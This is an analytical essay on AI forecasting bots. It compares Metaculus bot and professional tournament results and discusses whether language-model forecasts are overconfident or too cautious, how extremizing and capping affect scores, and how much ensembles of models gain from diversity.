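Metaculus tests AI forecasters, which it calls bots, against people who answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions between January and April. Outside developers built 111 of the bots. Just over half of the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. The others asked for a number or offered several choices.

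Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and they answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten professionals into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other 198 questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, the team forecast is the median. If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{pros}}$ are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened, the bot team's score is

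$$100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

An average score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, the bots typically gave it about 57%. With an average score of −1.25, the bots would have given it 69%.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
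| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The bots showed no progress against the professionals during the first four tournaments, then nearly closed the gap in the fifth. The interval for the professionals' small lead in the spring includes zero, so that lead could be luck. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. One possible explanation for this pattern is that the bot team was more cautious.

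The bots improved on every type of question:

| Type of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures, because the spring comparison had only 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. Some of the bots' advantage on numeric questions may come from the site's rules. Bots can submit an exact probability curve through software, while people have to shape theirs on a screen. The site also rejects any bot forecast that puts almost no probability inside the question's allowed range, which spares bots the penalty for their worst errors.

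The professionals did better against the bots individually than as a team. On the 99 shared questions, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and only two bots beat the tenth. The team results were probably much closer partly because the professionals had already learned from each other before Metaculus combined their forecasts. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could add more. With so many individuals in one ranking, some were also bound to finish too high or too low by chance.

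Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), published on 1 December, shows the teams even closer. The bot team scored −0.26, a difference from the professionals that is far from significant (p = 0.935). Only four of the ten professionals beat every bot this time. The team score changed too little since spring to be evidence of progress, so the two tournaments together suggest that the top bots are about as good as the professionals, but don't yet suggest that they are better.

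Bots have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a regular tournament for human forecasters. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup. In August, with the summer cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville compares these to "exhibition results" and doesn't treat them as proof that bots equal the best humans.

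### Why the rankings say little about calibration

The scores in these tournaments combine calibration with resolution, so the miscalibrated Forecaster B from the earlier example could tie with a perfectly calibrated forecaster who had slightly lower resolution.

The Brier score also doesn't show the direction of an error. If events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always gives them 90% and one who always gives them 70% both score 0.01 worse on average than one who always gives them 80%. On Metaculus's logarithmic score, by contrast, the overconfident forecaster loses about 4.4 points per question and the cautious one about 2.6. Either loss is larger than the 1.25 points that separated the two teams in spring, so the bots could in principle have overtaken the professionals just by correcting an error of this size. The overall scores don't show whether the bots' improvement since 2025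 came partly from better calibration or only from better information.

The best entries also differ greatly from a single model that answers once. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines the forecasts from several runs. Its developer's description doesn't show which of these parts helped. Metaculus concluded from a survey after its autumn 2025 tournament that when everyone uses a leading model, the software around it matters much more.

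Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which share one prompt but run on different models. Even these forecast each question five times and combine the answers. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers' systems improved.

The prompt for these bots works against the pressure toward one narrative. Before giving a probability on a yes-or-no question, the model must state what would happen if nothing changed, then describe one scenario that leads to "No" and another that leads to "Yes". The prompt also includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". Describing both scenarios resembles the "consider the opposite" technique, and the line about the status quo is a correction for expecting too much change. A good result for such a bot therefore doesn't show that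 a model would stay calibrated if a user asked it for one confident story.

The same bots do provide some evidence about longer reasoning. Metaculus ran standard and longer-reasoning versions of eight models, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher every time. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 without. All eight pairs answered the same questions, so they aren't eight independent tests. But if longer reasoning usually made models much too sure of their first opinion, the logarithmic score should have penalised them heavily. Any overconfidence it caused must have lowered their scores by less than better reasoning raised them.

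## Whether AI forecasters are too sure or too cautious

Tournament scores don't show whether AI forecasters are too confident or too cautious, and the studies that examine this disagree. Some describe models that stay too close to 50%, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Others find forecasts that are far too confident, and one report contains evidence of both.

### The case that models hedge

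Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system they built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten copies of a model, usually OpenAI's o3, search the news and forecast the same question separately. The system combines their forecasts and corrects the result with a formula.

The team applies the correction because it thinks language models "hedge too much and are too cautious". A model may forecast 60% for an event with an 85% chance, or 95% for an outcome that is certain. Changing the prompt did little to help. The team thinks this tendency likely comes from preference training (RLHF).

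They give two examples of o3's reasoning. In the first, o3 had to forecast whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over the next month. It calculated that such indexes rise in about 61% of months, then lowered its estimate from 62% to 60% because of various risks. The index rose. In the second, o3 had to forecast whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, but o3 cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

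Neither example shows much of a fault. The historical rate supports a forecast of about 60%, and one good month isn't enough evidence that the chance was higher. The month in the swimming question included the Paris Olympics, so the risk to the record was higher than usual. The model deliberately hedged on that question, but a forecast of 97% for an event that happens adds only 0.0009 to the Brier score. The correction's effect on the system's scores on 498 ForecastBench questions is better evidence.

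### What extremizing does, and what it can cost

The correction is a form of *Platt scaling*, which multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a coefficient $a$. In terms of the probability $p$, the new forecast is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

Multiplying log-odds by a coefficient above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*. This corrects a slope $\alpha$ above 1. For example, if a forecaster's stated log-odds are too small by a factor of 1.73, multiplying them by 1.73 corrects the calibration. The Bridgewater team used the square root of 3, about 1.73, which Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden had proposed in theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts.

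The table shows what this coefficient does to four forecasts. Extremizing improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more often than the frequency in the third column. The last two columns show how much extremizing is expected to worsen the score if the original forecast was right, with the log score in Metaculus points.

| Forecast | After extremizing | Break-even frequency | Brier cost if the forecast was right | Log-score cost if the forecast was right |
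|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 63% | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 87% | 81% | 0.014 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 95% | 90% | 0.011 | 7.6 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.001 | 4.8 |

If 60% was right, extremizing it adds only a small penalty under either score. The penalty for extremizing a correct 85% is about twice as large on the Brier score and more than seven times as large on the log score. The coefficient is also too small for the team's own example, in which a 60% forecast should have been 85%. Raising the forecast that far would take a coefficient of about 4.3.

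On the ForecastBench questions, extremizing clearly helped:

| Correction to the average of ten forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Coefficient of 1.73 | 0.1076 |
| Coefficient fitted to the same set of questions | 0.1071 |
| Coefficient fitted to an older set of questions | 0.1104 |

For the third row, the team corrected each question's forecast using a coefficient fitted to the other questions. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The coefficient fitted to older questions gave only a little more than half the gain, so the right amount of extremizing depends on the questions.

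This was a backtest, so leaked answers could have made the system look more cautious than it was. The team estimated that about 1.65% of the search results contained leaks. Leaks probably don't explain the result, because replacing the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50% worsened the Brier score by only 0.0007, while extremizing improved it by 0.0064.

### Whether preference training caused the caution

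The forecasts that improved were averages, and an average tends to be too cautious even if every forecast in it is calibrated. One reason, which the psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave in 2014, is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. A forecaster who should say 98% can be too high by at most 2 points but too low by many more, so averaging pulls the result toward 50%.

The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose an event starts at 50%, and two forecasters find separate pieces of evidence that each justify 70%. Their average is 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds:

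$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 5.4$$

which is a probability of about 84%. Both forecasters were right to say 70%, but their average is too cautious, and extremizing it with a coefficient of 2 gives the correct answer.

If the two forecasters had read the same article, 70% would already be correct and extremizing would do harm. Peker and Wilkening (2022), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, warn of a related problem with forecasters who share a biased starting point. Copies of one model may well share such a starting point. If ten copies find no news and all report a historical rate of 30%, extremizing lowers the average to 19%, even though none of them found evidence that the event is less likely.

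Alur and colleagues also tried different extremizing coefficients on the superforecasters' combined forecasts, which are the medians of about eight people's forecasts. A coefficient of 1.72 gave the best score, almost exactly the value they had used for the AI system. Superforecasters aren't trained with RLHF, so a benefit from extremizing doesn't by itself show that training caused a flaw.

The AI system's own best coefficient was higher, at 2.27, which turns 60% into 71% instead of 67%. The difference could come from some extra caution in the models, from the ten copies sharing less of their evidence than the superforecasters did, or from chance.

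To show that preference training causes this caution, researchers would have to compare single forecasts from the same model before and after the training. The Bridgewater team didn't do this, and says only that RLHF is the likely cause. Their result doesn't refute the hypothesis either, because training could have made a very cautious model more confident but still too cautious.

### Less extreme than the professionals, with reason

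Metaculus' 2024 tournaments for bots and professionals seem to support the claim that models hedge. Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, which covers the third quarter, reports that the professionals often went below 2% or above 90%, while the median forecast of nine leading bots stayed closer to 50%. In the fourth quarter, Metaculus compared the professionals with a single bot, pgodzinai, which had done much better than its rivals. The lowest fifth of the professionals' forecasts averaged 2%, compared with 7% for the bot, and the highest fifth averaged 87%, compared with 76% for the bot.

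But both the bot and the professionals were well calibrated. On average, the professionals gave events that happened a probability 44 percentage points higher than events that didn't, while the bot's gap was 26 points. The bot had less relevant knowledge, so less extreme forecasts were appropriate. Pushing them closer to 0% or 100% would have made them look more like the professionals' forecasts without adding the professionals' knowledge.

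Phil Godzin, the bot's developer, was also partly responsible for its caution. In his prompt, he told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that only 35% of Metaculus questions resolve yes. The bot then discarded the two most extreme of its eight forecasts and averaged the rest.

The third-quarter bots were not well calibrated, mainly because they overestimated the chance of yes. Events they gave 29% happened only 12% of the time. They had forecast between 70% and 75% on the five questions where they did worst against the professionals, and all five resolved no. They also gave too much probability to ranges. When Metaculus split a range into two parts, such as two bands for the total value of all cryptocurrencies, the bots' probabilities for the parts added up to 1.24 times their probability for the whole, compared with 1.02 times for the professionals.

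Subtracting a constant from the log-odds corrects a lean toward high forecasts because it lowers every forecast. Extremizing does not, because it raises forecasts above 50%. With a coefficient of 1.73, it improves a 29% forecast by lowering it to about 17%, but it raises a 72% forecast that is already too high to 84%. Subtracting the constant that takes 30% to 20%, the adjustment Metaculus suggested, would also take 70% down to about 58%. In its next report, Metaculus described the same bots as having looked underconfident, which shows how easily people can mistake a lean for underconfidence when they look at only part of a calibration curve.

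These comparisons are rough, since a fifth of the shared questions is only about 20. They are also old, and Metaculus found the bots almost level with the professionals by spring 2026. Today's best bots could probably justify more extreme forecasts than the 2024 bots could.

### Overconfidence without fresh evidence

The Bridgewater report also contains one of the clearest signs of overconfidence. In August 2025 the team ran its system on live prediction markets, with and without search, and hid the market prices from it. Sixty-four of the markets had closed by 26 August.

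| Forecaster | Brier score on 64 closed markets |
|---|---|
| With search | 0.1002 |
| Market price | 0.1111 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Without search | 0.3609 |

The expected Brier score of a calibrated forecast $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is never above 0.25, the score a forecaster who knows nothing useful can get by always answering 50%. A score of 0.36 therefore suggests that the forecasts were much too confident, or that the forecaster had very bad luck. Someone who was right only half the time would get this score by being 83% confident in every answer.

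The extremizing formula may have contributed. The team switched it off for its other search experiments but doesn't say whether it did so here. If it was on, it raised a forecast of about 72% to the 83% in this comparison. But a forecaster who said 72% and was right half the time would still score 0.30, so removing the formula wouldn't be enough to produce a good score.

Without search, o3 had to rely on training data that ended more than a year before the questions. Even without search, it did much better in the ForecastBench backtest, scoring 0.1230, and the best form of search improved this only to 0.1140. Those questions dated from July 2024, much closer to the end of o3's training data, and many were about statistics with a long history. On 1,750 live markets that were still open, the forecasts typically differed from the market price by about 30 percentage points without search and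 23 with it. Outdated training data evidently hurt the forecasts most on markets that were about to close, where a recent event may already have largely settled the answer.

A model that can search may still rely on old figures. In late 2024, the bot pgodzinai forecast whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. It gave a probability of 3%, and in its comments it valued Nvidia at $1.2 trillion, when the actual value was $3.6 trillion. The professionals, who had the right figure, said 72%. Nvidia did not finish the year in first place, so the bot earned one of its best scores against the professionals despite using an outdated figure.

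Models can still be overconfident when given news, as in Lu's test of direct prompts. Those forecasts also combined several answers, so averaging doesn't always leave a model too cautious.

### Recalibrating and capping the bots

Metaculus (2026) tested Platt scaling on forecasts from its bot tournaments in the first half of 2025. It reports that the correction improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains were statistically significant, and the gain on yes-or-no questions was two and a half times Bridgewater's.

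This result shows that the bots were miscalibrated, but not that they hedged, because Metaculus doesn't say which way the correction moved their forecasts. Platt scaling can also pull forecasts toward 50%, which happens when the fitted coefficient is below 1. The full version of the formula adds a constant that can remove a lean toward yes. The bots had leaned toward yes in 2024, so some of the gain may have come from lowering all their forecasts.

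Many developers guard against overconfidence by *capping*, which means keeping every forecast within fixed limits. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* collected answers from 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament. Among the roughly 30 prize winners, those who capped tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). In the top 15, 47% of bots used a cap, compared with 29% in the lower half of the winners.

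Capping a bot's forecasts can improve its logarithmic score by limiting the damage from rare, confident mistakes. Suppose a bot forecasts 99% and its developer caps the forecast at 95%. The cap lowers the score by about 4 points if the event happens and raises it by 161 if it doesn't, so it improves the average score if more than 2.5% of the bot's 99% forecasts fail. A bot that sometimes misreads a question or trusts an old article could easily fail that often, even if its reasoning is otherwise well calibrated. An improvement from capping therefore wouldn't mean that the bot's 70% forecasts should be lower.

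Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?*, which covers spring 2026, reports that capping no longer correlated with scores (−0.03). The spring survey isn't an exact repeat, because it compared all bots with at least 100 scored questions, whereas the autumn figure compared only prize winners. But the autumn result was one of many that Metaculus calculated from a small group, and some of those were bound to look strong by chance.

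In the same spring survey, bots that extremized their forecasts tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation isn't significant after Metaculus corrects for testing 33 features, and weaker developers may have been more inclined to use formulas. Still, if hedging were the bots' main fault, bots that extremized would be expected to score higher. The tournament's scoring may partly explain the result, because a logarithmic score penalizes unnecessary extremizing much more than the Brier score that Bridgewater used.

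Developers' accounts are just as divided. In Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one developer reports finishing 20th in the autumn with a simple bot, then falling to about 63rd after adding extremizing and several other features. Two others tried extremizing and removed it because it seemed to make their forecasts worse. Another recommends calibrating forecasts after the model has answered, and another thinks many bots would benefit from capping their forecasts. Few of these developers could test one change at a time, so their accounts are better evidence that the question is unsettled than evidence for any particular answer.

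### How both findings can be true

One possible explanation is that single forecasts are overconfident while their averages are too cautious. Suppose a model forecasts equal numbers of two kinds of question, one where the event happens 90% of the time and one where it happens 10% of the time. On the first kind, four out of five runs give 97%, and the fifth, which missed an important article, gives 3%. On the second kind, four give 3% and one gives 97%.

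A single forecast of 97% then comes true only 74% of the time, which is severe overconfidence. But on the first kind of question, the five runs average 78% for events that happen 90% of the time. Extremizing that average with Bridgewater's coefficient raises it to the correct 90%. Applying the same coefficient to a single forecast of 97% raises it to 99.8%, making it even more overconfident.

Alur and colleagues describe o3's individual runs as unstable, with missed information and occasional outliers, so the single forecasts could be overconfident even though extremizing the combined forecast helped. They didn't publish the calibration of the single forecasts. Combining forecasts can't fully explain why extremizing helped, however, because most of the leading Metaculus bots also combine several forecasts, yet extremizing has a poor record there.

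The same model could also be overconfident in one kind of output and too cautious in another. Much of the evidence that training causes overconfidence comes from token probabilities or from how often a model repeats an answer, whereas the evidence of hedging comes from the probabilities it writes in its answers.

Written probabilities aren't always too cautious, though. The 0.36 without search came from written probabilities, and the model that produced it was by default the same o3 that hedged about the swimming record. The difference came from the evidence available. Current news gave the model details and risks to take into account, and without it the forecasts apparently didn't allow enough for how much might have changed since the model's training.

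The direction of the error may also change from one model to the next. One developer in the spring survey switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through the tournament and blamed a poor result on the model's overconfidence. This is one anecdote, and bots that used the model for their final forecasts scored slightly better than others on average, though not significantly. But if a developer fits a fixed correction to a cautious model, it will make the forecasts of an overconfident successor worse, and the developer may not find out until enough questions have resolved to fit a new correction.

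## Combining several lines of reasoning

Most AI systems in forecasting tournaments combine several forecasts of each question into an *ensemble*. This looks like an easy way to draw on several lines of reasoning. Each run of a model may rely on a single narrative, but if the runs rely on different narratives, their average reflects all of them. How well this works depends on how much the runs differ.

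### Why an average beats its typical member

Suppose one run forecasts 60% and another 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The average forecast, 75%, has a squared error of 0.0625. If the event doesn't happen, the two errors average 0.585, and the error of the average forecast is 0.5625. In both cases, the average forecast's squared error is 0.0225 lower than the average of the two runs' errors.

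It helps because squared error is *convex*, meaning that it grows faster and faster as a forecast moves away from the outcome. Moving the worse forecast toward the middle therefore saves more than moving the better one costs. For forecasts $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ with average $\bar p$, and an outcome $o$,

$$(\bar p - o)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - o)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2$$

The left side is the error of the average forecast, and the first term on the right is the average error of the individual forecasts. The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree, and it is exactly the amount by which averaging reduces the error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to explain why an accurate model can add almost nothing to an ensemble. If its forecasts agree with those of the other members, the last term stays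 small.

The identity guarantees that the average scores at least as well as a member picked at random, but not that it matches the best member. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 language models and a group of people ranked business ventures by their prospects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone produced better rankings than the top three models combined, all 20 models combined, or all the models and people combined. But the researchers identified the best model from the results, which a forecaster doesn't have when choosing a model.

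### Why shared errors survive averaging

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. Suppose each forecast's error, measured against the event's true probability, has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two forecasts have correlation $\rho$. If the errors average zero, the error of an average of $n$ forecasts has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

The table shows how far the error variance falls compared with a single forecast.

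| Correlation between errors | 3 forecasts | 10 forecasts | Unlimited forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 72% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 18% | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts reduces the variance by only 18%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 20% in total. Ten such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for groups of language models, caused by questions that are hard for all of them.

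In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how strongly the errors of different companies' models correlate. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without searching the web. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people.

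The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' forecasts are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses, and their forecasts of heads varied independently around 50% by about 10 points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96, because both forecasts would be too low whenever the coin landed heads and too high whenever it landed tails. The comparison with people is therefore meaningful only if the human figures were calculated the same way.

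In Spiro's results, all three models' forecasts were biased toward yes, by 12 points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging the forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points, which is less than Gemini's but more than Claude's. Adding more models with the same bias wouldn't reduce it.

### Whether training makes models more alike

Spiro suggests three reasons for the shared errors: the models learn from much of the same text, preference training may push them toward similar ideas of a helpful answer, and their designs are similar. The study doesn't test these explanations against each other. But on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases varied by subject in much the same way as the models' did (a correlation of 0.87). So the models may have picked up these biases from the human writing they learned from, although the comparison covers only five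 subjects.

The evidence on preference training is indirect. In tests of OLMo-2 at each stage of its training, post-training narrowed the range of answers the model gave when it was supposed to vary them. This narrowing could make ten runs of one model more alike. Models from different companies wouldn't necessarily become more alike, since each could narrow its answers around a different view. A direct test would measure how strongly forecasts correlate across several base models, and then across their post-trained versions.

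Some post-training may even make a model's forecasts more distinctive. Aitchison and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that their company, Mantic, had trained to forecast. Its forecasts differed from Gemini 3 Pro's more than GPT-5's or Kimi K2.5's did. They don't give the same measurement for the model before this training, so the difference may have been there from the start.

### Choosing one account or keeping several

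Alur and colleagues come closest to testing a hedgehog's method against a fox's. Their AIA Forecaster runs the same model ten times on each question, and they compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts into one. Their two sets of results use different baselines for a single forecast, so the table includes both.

| Method | Brier score | Single forecast in the same comparison | Improvement |
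|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 | 0.1182 | 0.0042 |
| Median of ten forecasts | 0.1138 | 0.1182 | 0.0044 |
| A model picks the best forecast | 0.1191 | 0.1199 | 0.0008 |
| A model weighs all ten | 0.1168 | 0.1199 | 0.0031 |
| A supervisor searches for more evidence | 0.1125 | 0.1199 | 0.0074 |

The baselines differ by 0.0017, more than the 0.0015 between the mean and the supervisor. Differences this small should be interpreted cautiously, but the mean falls between the supervisor and the model that weighs all ten, whether one compares scores or improvements.

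When the model saw all ten forecasts and the reasoning behind them and picked one, its choice improved on a random pick by only 0.0008. The persuasiveness of the reasoning was evidently a poor guide to the forecast's accuracy.

Weighing all ten accounts did worse than simple arithmetic, although it sounds much more like what a fox does. Alur and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. An unusual forecast from one run needs an unusual argument to support it, which may stand out when the other nine arguments are similar.

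The supervisor had a different task:

1. It looked for points on which the ten runs disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened.
2. It searched the news for evidence that would settle those points.
3. It made a new forecast and rated its confidence that the change was in the right direction.
4. The system used the new forecast if that confidence was high. Otherwise it kept the mean.

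This method had the best score, but unlike the weaker "weigh all ten" method, it involved collecting new evidence and defaulting to the mean when in doubt. The experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

For squared error, the mean's gain of 0.0042 equals the average squared distance between the runs and their mean, so a typical run was only about 6.5 percentage points from the mean (7.7 with the other baseline). Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the random variation between runs. Removing the last tenth would improve the score by another 0.0005 to 0.0007, so even the average of unlimited runs would score about 0.1134. The supervisor scored slightly better, at 0.1125. If the difference isn't luck, the searches added information that no average of the original runs could have supplied.

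A separate test on 1,610 prediction-market questions is consistent with this. The score improved sharply as the number of runs rose from one to five, but only modestly from five to 15.

### What a different model adds

If copies of one model mostly agree, adding a different model should help more than adding another copy. Aitchison and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

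They then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. The table uses Metaculus's rescaled log score, on which a perfect forecast scores 100.

| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b | about 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but it was the hardest to replace because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable, and combining them gained at most 0.6 points over the better one alone. Adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points.

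The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which favours lucky combinations. They give no confidence intervals and recommend trusting the ranking more than the sizes of the losses. Their finding that the best team never relied on one model is also weaker than it sounds, because the limit of three forecasts per model ruled out a single-model team.

Differences in reasoning might be a better guide to useful diversity than differences in brand. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) had 25 models answer 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and planning. They converted the models' written reasoning into lists of numbers representing its content and style, averaged each model's lists, and sorted the models into three groups by the similarity of their averages. They then formed a three-model crowd from the most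 typical member of each group, which were Qwen 2.5 72B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4.

They tested this crowd on 100 questions from each of two forecasting benchmarks, all about events after the models' training data ended. The benchmarks use different scales, but higher is better on both.

| Forecaster | Models | FutureX-Past | Bench to the Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model with the best record on other questions | 1 | 0.265 | 0.790 |
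| Three models chosen at random (average) | 3 | 0.274 | 0.771 |
| All models | 25 | 0.296 | 0.800 |
| Most typical model from each group | 3 | 0.302 | 0.810 |
| Four most dissimilar models from each group | 12 | 0.272 | 0.780 |

The three-model crowd did slightly better than the crowd of all 25 models, at about a fifth of the cost. But its lead on Bench to the Future was a single question, and 8% of random trios beat it on that benchmark, as did 17% on FutureX-Past. A different method of grouping the models produced a trio that scored 0.830 on Bench to the Future but only 0.270 on FutureX-Past.

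Ties are another problem. When the three answers on FutureX-Past had equal support, the researchers took the one that came first alphabetically. Depending on how ties are broken, the three-model crowd's score could vary by 0.052, far more than its lead of 0.006.

The most dissimilar models may have done poorly because a model can differ from the others simply by being worse. Across 498 possible crowds, those whose members reasoned more differently tended to score higher on FutureX-Past than others of similar size (a correlation of 0.21). There was no such pattern on Bench to the Future. Chetlapalli and colleagues think this is because the crowd's answer there was the median probability, which an unusual view is less able to change. They scored only whether that probability was on the right side of 50%, so the study doesn't show whether diverse reasoning improves calibration.

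### Combining weaker models

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, do report calibration. They took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench and formed 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group they identified the most accurate model, then tested whether pairs of weaker models could match it when combined, for a total of 1,121 pairs. They used half of the questions to set each model's weight and the other half to score the combined forecasts.

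| Way of combining two forecasts | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |

The first column sets a low bar, because a group counts as a success if any one of its pairs succeeds, and groups have about 70 pairs on average. The second column is more relevant to someone who has to choose a pair beforehand. It shows that the simple mean of two weaker models rarely matched the best model, although it usually beat both models in the pair.

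Learned weights on probabilities did much better, but this method can correct a bias toward yes shared by both models as well as combine their forecasts. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn two forecasts of 50% into 40%. The log-odds version can't do this, because the log-odds of 50% are zero and stay zero whatever the weights. This difference could explain much of the gap between the two learned methods.

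The calibration results fit that explanation. With learned weights on probabilities, 69% of pairs had a calibration error no larger than the best model's, compared with 26% for the log-odds version. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models can't generally account for the gains in accuracy, so combining the forecasts evidently helps too. But correcting a bias the models share requires a record of past outcomes, which a plain average doesn't use.

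Adding more models brought little further improvement. With three weaker models, some combination matched the best model in 12 of the 16 groups, but with four or five, the number fell back to 11.

### What tournament bots gained

Of the 29 prize winners who answered Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, 25 (86%) had bots that combined forecasts. This doesn't show that combining forecasts made them win, and the spring 2026 survey found no advantage. In that survey, bots that combined forecasts scored slightly lower than others (a correlation of −0.19), as did those that used more than one model (−0.10). Neither result is significant, and the respondents weren't a representative sample.

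Metaculus also tested teams of different sizes against its professional forecasters in spring 2026, adding bots in order of their scores on other questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten all scored around −2. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, these scores correspond to the single bot giving it about 67% and the teams about 69%. The four-bot team did best, but Metaculus considers the differences among the small teams too noisy to rank them.

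Performance fell as the team grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50. This doesn't show that size itself does harm, because each new bot was weaker than the last. The weaker bots' errors didn't cancel out well enough to make up for their lower accuracy. Many of the bots already combined several forecasts, which left less random variation for a team to remove.

An easier way to try to create diversity is to give copies of one model different personalities, such as an optimist and a sceptic. Metaculus tried this with an informal bot in early 2025 and in an unpublished experiment with a sample of 30, and found little or no improvement. One of the autumn winners called using several personas a mistake and said that the model in the final stage was bad at being genuinely critical. The evidence is limited, but the result is plausible because a persona changes a model's instructions while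 leaving its training, and usually the information it receives, the same.

One open-source bot's developer instead added Grok to a group of other leading models because Grok's forecasts correlated less with theirs, as in Mantic's study. The bot came 11th out of 173, but its ranking can't show how much Grok contributed.

### Whether an ensemble can replace a fox

Averaging worked well for Tetlock's hedgehogs because different hedgehogs believed in rival theories. Ten runs of the AIA Forecaster are more like ten forecasts from one hedgehog than forecasts from ten hedgehogs with different theories. The runs typically differed from their mean by only about 7 percentage points, and averaging them improved the Brier score by about 4 or 5%.

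Averaging forecasts from several runs tempers confidence that varies from run to run, sometimes so much that the average needs extremizing (moving back toward 0% or 100%). But it doesn't correct overconfidence that the runs share. If they all rely on the same misleading article and forecast 97%, the average is also 97%.

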